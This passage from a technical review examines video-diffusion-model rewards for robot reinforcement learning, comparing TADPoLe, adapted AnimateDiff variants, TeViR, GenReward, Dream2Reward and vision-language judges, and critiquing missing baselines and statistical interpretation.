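in place of the score itself. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering at a score of 0.8 then costs 0.008 per step instead of earning 0.8. Over a whole episode the discounted payments cancel except for the first and last scores, so an agent can't accumulate reward by staying put. The last step towards the goal would still be unattractive if the score drops there, but only once. For TADPoLe the drawback is noise, because the difference between two independently noised scores has twice the variance of one score. Averaging several noise samples per frame would help, at the price of more computation.

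Researchers could also vary the weight of the text reward. At a weight of zero, the agent receives only the success signal and never opens the door. At the published weight, it sometimes opens the door but usually fails to close the window. A smaller weight, or one that shrinks during training, might give the arm enough guidance to reach the handle without hindering it later. Huang and colleagues found that, in their own method, too small a weight on the success signal gave the agent too little information about finishing the task.

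### The missing comparisons

The Door Open results show that the diffusion reward can help, but not that the prompt is the reason. Huang and colleagues found that adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which uses no information about the task, improved on the sparse signal alone for some moderately difficult Meta-World tasks. Any reward that changes where the arm goes might occasionally lead it to a door handle. Training agents on Door Open with an unrelated prompt, or with "closing a door", would show how much the words contribute.

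Luo and colleagues also call TADPoLe a promising replacement for Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards, but they report no agents trained on those rewards. *MVR* (2026), which computes a visual reward from several camera views, compares its own method with the hand-written rewards on four tasks. Agents trained on its visual reward plus the success signal reached 90% success on a hammering task, compared with 20% for the hand-written reward. On a task that involved pushing an object back, they reached 0%, compared with 60% for the hand-written reward. The experiment has no run with the success signal alone, so it is unclear how much of the 90% came from the visual reward.

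The most important missing experiment is training with TADPoLe's reward but without the success signal. Huang and colleagues removed the signal from their own method on two tasks with a simulated hand, and performance fell sharply, though less for opening a door than for hammering a nail. They suggest the door was easier because an open door is also an unfamiliar state, so their method's novelty bonus partly rewarded the task itself. TADPoLe has no such bonus. Chen and colleagues then tried Huang's method without the signal on Meta-World, where it failed on most tasks within two million steps. On door closing, the agent learned the task and then lost the ability.

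Both experiments used video models trained on experts doing the tasks, so TADPoLe, which uses a general-purpose model, would probably need the success signal at least as much. A simulator can provide this signal automatically because it already tracks every object's position. On a real robot, someone has to supply it, and Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier to detect success for theirs. Luo and colleagues' results don't show whether the arm would learn to finish any of the twelve tasks from a text prompt alone.

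## Adapting the model to the agent's environment, and later video-based rewards

AnimateDiff was trained on internet videos, which probably included few of simulated robot arms. Its rewards may therefore fail because the frames or the movements differ from those in its training videos. In a 2025 study, Luo and colleagues kept the Video-TADPoLe reward but adapted the underlying model with pictures or videos from the simulator.

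### Ways to adapt the model

Direct finetuning trains AnimateDiff further, in the usual way, on captioned videos from the simulator. Luo and colleagues updated only the motion module, which connects frames over time. They warn that training on only a few videos can make a model lose what it learned from internet data.

Subject customisation needs only still images, which show the model how the subject looks but not how it moves. It uses DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model what one particular subject looks like. For each environment, the researchers finetuned Stable Diffusion on about 20 images with captions such as "a photo of [D] robot arm", where "[D]" is a rare word that the model learns to associate with that arm. They then put the finetuned image network and text encoder into AnimateDiff and kept its original motion module.

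Probabilistic adaptation leaves AnimateDiff unchanged and trains a separate video model on the simulator videos. This model has about 109 million parameters, compared with AnimateDiff's 1.5 billion. Let $\epsilon^S$ be the small model's prediction and $\epsilon^A$ AnimateDiff's, with subscripts $c$ and $u$ for conditional and unconditional. The combined prediction is

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon^S_u + \alpha\left(\epsilon^S_c + \gamma\,\epsilon^A_c - \epsilon^S_u\right),$$

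where $\alpha$ is the strength of the text guidance and $\gamma$ is the weight of the other model. The inverse version, which Luo and colleagues introduced, swaps the two models, so that AnimateDiff leads and the small model supplies details of the simulator:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{inv}} = \epsilon^A_u + \alpha\left(\epsilon^A_c + \gamma\,\epsilon^S_c - \epsilon^A_u\right).$$

Both formulas were made for generating videos, and it isn't obvious how to use them in a reward. If both models predicted the noise perfectly, the inverse formula would return $1 + \alpha\gamma$ times the true noise. With $\alpha = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which Luo and colleagues list only for generating plans, the result would be 2.25 times the true noise. A reconstruction term computed this way would penalise perfect predictions, so the log-ratio interpretation doesn't carry over. Luo and colleagues also don't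 explain how the combined models produce the unconditional prediction that the reward also needs.

### Walking

For the humanoid and the dog, the videos were 20 demonstrations of walking, so walking was not a new task for the models trained on them. The table shows ground-truth returns over five runs.

| Model behind the reward | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, unadapted | 145.8 (± 48.2) | 60.2 (± 8.8) |
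| Small model alone | 2.4 (± 0.3) | 76.2 (± 29.5) |
| Direct finetuning | 111.5 (± 106.4) | 44.6 (± 44.3) |
| Subject customisation | 174.7 (± 42.7) | 117.9 (± 49.7) |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 1.8 (± 0.2) | 11.3 (± 0.9) |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 92.6 (± 51.1) | 88.7 (± 9.0) |

Subject customisation nearly doubled the dog's return, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. A dog can apparently earn about 60 points without walking, so the rise to 118 probably reflects real movement. The humanoid's gain is only about one standard error and could be due to chance.

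Adaptation is probably not the only difference between the compared models. The results for unadapted AnimateDiff, including the standard deviations, are almost identical to those from 2024, so they probably come from the same runs. The adapted models used eight-frame windows and may have used the newer prompts, which replace "dog" with "pharaoh hound". Long windows lowered returns in 2024, so they are unlikely to explain the dog's improvement, but the new wording might.

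Expert videos helped less than still images and often did harm. The humanoid learned almost nothing with the small model, even though the model's training data showed exactly the desired behaviour. Luo and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to represent these bodies' movements. Direct finetuning gave very uneven results for the humanoid, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the mean. But they found that it worked best for new prompts such as "a dog jumping". That evidence is qualitative because the simulator has no ground-truth reward for jumping.

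### Robot arms

For Meta-World, Luo and colleagues took 25 expert videos from each of seven tasks. They then trained agents on nine tasks, of which only Door Close and Coffee Push appeared in the videos. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three agents per task.

| Task | Unadapted | Small model alone | Direct finetuning | Subject customisation | Probabilistic | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
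| Door Close | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| Door Open | 0 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 65.6 |
| Window Close | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 98.9 |
| Window Open | 31.1 | 33.3 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Drawer Close | 98.9 | 74.4 | 95.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the other four | 23.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| Average of all nine | 39.8 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 40.2 | 68.3 |

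Many of these averages come from agents that either always succeeded or never did. A rate of 33.3% with the published standard deviations, for example, means that one agent always succeeded and two never did. The paper gives the standard deviation for this result as 47.1 in some rows and 57.7 in others, evidently because it mixes two formulas, so the published deviations aren't directly comparable.

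Even so, the inverse method's 28-point gain is unlikely to be luck, since its standard error is at most about 11 points. Luo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with AnimateLCM, another text-to-video model, and success rose from 37.5% to 65.2%. The difference was clearest on Door Open, where five of the six agents trained with the inverse method across the two video models learned to open the door, while none of the six trained with an unadapted model did. The 4-point gain from subject customisation could easily be due to chance. It combines large improvements on the two window tasks with a complete failure to open drawers or press buttons.

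The 68.3% is hard to interpret because the 2025 paper doesn't make clear whether its agents also received a sparse success signal, as those in the 2024 robot-arm experiments did. It describes policies that maximise the Video-TADPoLe reward, which suggests that they had no such signal, but it also states that the experiments follow the earlier set-up. In 2024, agents trained on the success signal alone averaged 67.4% on the same nine tasks. If the 2025 agents received the signal too, the best adapted reward added almost nothing on average, although it still helped with Door Open. If they didn't, a text prompt and an adapted video model guided the arm about as well as the simulator's own success test, which would be a far stronger result than anything in the 2024 paper. Training the same agents with and without the signal would show whether the adapted reward works this well on its own.

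### Appearance, movement and language

The dog's improvement suggests that appearance was one source of error, since subject customisation supplied no information about movement. This fits the finding that diffusion classifiers lose accuracy when pictures change style. But DreamBooth also retrained the text encoder, which changed the link between words and pictures. Also, if all 20 pictures of the dog show it upright, the model may associate the new word with an upright posture, which is part of the task. Repeating the experiment with pictures of a fallen dog would test this.

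On the robot-arm tasks, the inverse method did much better than subject customisation. It had learned from videos showing movement in the simulator, but that information alone doesn't explain its success, because direct finetuning and ordinary probabilistic adaptation used the same videos and reached only 31% and 40%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the small model responds unreliably to text on new tasks, and that the inverse method works because it relies more on AnimateDiff for language. If so, the reward depends on both familiarity with the simulator and accurate interpretation of the prompt.

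Another of their tests supports this account. They added noise to simulator videos up to level 700, removed it in ten steps using the task prompt, and compared the results with real simulator videos using the Fréchet video distance, a counterpart of FID for video. On tasks outside the adaptation data, the distance was 2,643 for unadapted AnimateDiff, 1,712 after subject customisation, 682 for the inverse method and 610 for the small model alone. The small model restored the videos most faithfully but gave the least useful reward, so a model can evidently reproduce the look of a simulator very well without distinguishing good behaviour from bad.

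None of this isolates the effect of movement. A researcher could isolate it by training the small model on the same videos with each clip replaced by a single repeated frame. If the inverse method still reached about 68%, the videos must have helped mainly through appearance.

Adaptation also weakens the claim that the method is zero-shot. The robot-arm models learned from 175 expert videos, which can't be recorded until there are experts. Most of the tested tasks were new, so the method still avoids the need for new demonstrations for each additional task. Subject customisation is closer to the original zero-shot idea because still images are easy to render, but it needs one good recording for policy discrimination.

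Luo and colleagues found some evidence that poor demonstrations may be enough. The inverse method's average success held up when they used new videos from an agent that took random actions 70% of the time. But that experiment used the video model as a planner, where the model generates eight future frames and a separate network infers which action leads from one frame to the next. Results from planning don't carry over reliably to rewards. For example, the inverse combination never opened the door when used as a planner. Luo and colleagues concede that such differences are hard to explain.

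Their next project, *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), moved further towards planning. A video model trained on simulator demonstrations generates plans, and the researchers finetune it on the attempts that succeed. In Meta-World, they switched off the internet-trained model by default because simulated images differ from real ones. They kept it as an option for a real robot arm, where it helped with new combinations of colours and objects.

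### Comparing the agent with a generated video

Other researchers have used video models to generate a depiction of success and then rewarded the agent for resembling it. Chen and colleagues take this approach in TeViR because, they argue, rewards based on prediction likelihood account only for the near future and encourage the agent to reduce the model's uncertainty instead of leading it to a distant goal. These objections concern methods such as VIPER, and the paper doesn't compare TeViR with TADPoLe.

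TeViR generates eight images of the whole task from the first camera frame and a text description. At each step, it finds the generated image that best matches the current frame, among those the agent has already reached. The reward includes the similarity between the two and 0.125 times the image's position in the sequence, so matching image 2 adds 0.25 and matching image 6 adds 0.75. The agent also gets an extra point when the frame resembles the last image, and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Because later images earn more, the agent has less reason to stop halfway, but a nearly closed window may still look enough like a closed one to earn the extra point.

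The generated video doesn't have to be very good. When Chen and colleagues added noise to it at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, agents still succeeded in 97% of attempts at pressing a handle and 90% at closing a window. A planner that followed the same noisy videos never succeeded. A planner has to convert each image into an action, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning can find its own way to the goal. On two real-robot tasks, TeViR combined with a success signal succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 65% and 90% for the signal alone. But the video model had learned from 30 expert videos per task and camera view, which is much more specific information than TADPoLe uses.

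Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) include TADPoLe as a baseline in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that existing rewards make too little use of what video models can generate. Their method, GenReward, generates a goal video and rewards the agent according to how similar its recent frames are to that video, comparing compressed versions of both. It also picks one frame as a goal image and rewards actions that seem likely to lead to it.

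They tested it on five difficult Meta-World tasks, such as picking an object out of a hole. TADPoLe did worse than the other baselines, and in their example from Bin Picking, its arm never touched the puck. They plot TADPoLe's returns without giving the numbers and leave it out of a further table of results on other tasks. The finding is consistent with TADPoLe's earlier failures on pick-and-place tasks.

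The comparison is hard to interpret because GenReward also includes the environment's own reward, which in the main experiments is Meta-World's hand-written dense reward. It isn't clear whether the TADPoLe agents also received that reward. If they did, adding TADPoLe made a good reward worse. If they didn't, GenReward had a large advantage unrelated to video.

The source of GenReward's own gains is also unclear. On Bin Picking, the return rose from 398 with the dense reward alone to 822 with GenReward. But the video similarity has a weight of 0.01, and the method computes it only every 128 steps in episodes of 256 steps, so its direct contribution is tiny. The term for the goal image might contribute more, since its values have no fixed upper limit. Wang and colleagues also tested faulty goal videos in which objects teleported. The return on Pick Place was 454 with the dense reward alone,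 574 with faulty videos and 796 with ordinary ones, so the faulty videos produced about a third of the improvement that ordinary ones did.

### Predicted change against denoising error

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Dream2Reward*. They argue that denoising error and likelihood measure how well a model fits its observations, which can depend on appearance or the model's quality rather than on whether the robot moved correctly. Their model learns from successful robot trajectories and videos of people handling objects. Given a text instruction and the recent frames, it predicts how a compressed version of the image should change over the next half second.

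Let $v$ be the predicted change, $u$ the actual change, and $m$ the length of the shorter divided by the length of the longer. The reward is

$$r = m\cos(u, v) - 0.3\,(1 - m).$$

A movement that matches the prediction exactly scores 1, and one of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1. A movement in the right direction but half as large scores 0.35. If nothing moves when something should, the score is about −0.3. Because this reward depends on the direction of movement, opening a drawer and closing it should get very different scores under the same instruction. It also penalises the stalling that scoring single frames can encourage.

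Zhang and colleagues then tested denoising error with the same trained network. They used 400 recordings of a real robot, 234 of them successful, and measured how often a success scored better than a failure. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison of movements gave 95%, while denoising error gave 46% over all recordings and an average of 27% within each task, so failures usually scored better than successes at the same task. A likely reason is that a stalled robot is easy to predict. VIPER's model similarly gave high likelihood to videos in which nothing moved.

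This is strong evidence against rewarding low error alone, but unlike TADPoLe, the test doesn't subtract an unconditional error. Repeating it with that subtraction would show whether the reconstruction term can separate success from failure on a real robot.

The mix of recordings may also inflate the 95%. All the failures came from a trained policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, so a score could do well just by distinguishing human control from the policy's movements. Testing on only the policy's 200 attempts, 34 of which succeeded, would avoid this problem.

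Some researchers still use denoising error. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on a method that rewards a humanoid when a frozen diffusion model has a low error on its movements. The model was trained on reference motions instead of images, and it takes no text. The agent's movements therefore have the same form as the training data, with no rendering to make them look unfamiliar.

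### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words or scores, can also judge an agent. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) say in their survey *Robotic Video World Models* that such models generalise better than rewards computed from a video model's predictions, but warn that hallucinations by vision-language models can mislead the agent. The survey's table of representative video-based rewards includes VIPER and the method of Huang and colleagues, but not TADPoLe.

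The researchers also tried using a vision-language model instead of the simulator's success test to select attempts for finetuning the self-improving planner. After four rounds on 12 new Meta-World tasks, average success was 38.4% with the vision-language model and 44.2% with the simulator's test. Both versions had started at 17% or less, so most of the improvement remained despite the model's imperfect judgments. The model only had to accept or reject finished attempts, which is easier than scoring every step.

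Zhang and colleagues compared step-by-step rewards from Dream2Reward on their real robot with those from ROBOMETER and Robo-Dopamine, two vision-language reward models trained on robot data. They used the rewards to label recorded attempts, then used the labels to guide a robot policy. In 200 trials on four tasks, the policy succeeded 17% of the time without guidance, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine, 28% with ROBOMETER and 34.5% with Dream2Reward. The gap between ROBOMETER and Dream2Reward is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. Dream2Reward scored 95% at separating successes from failures and ROBOMETER scored 93%. Robo-Dopamine scored only 41%, often because its estimate of progress stayed high after the robot had dropped an object or stalled.
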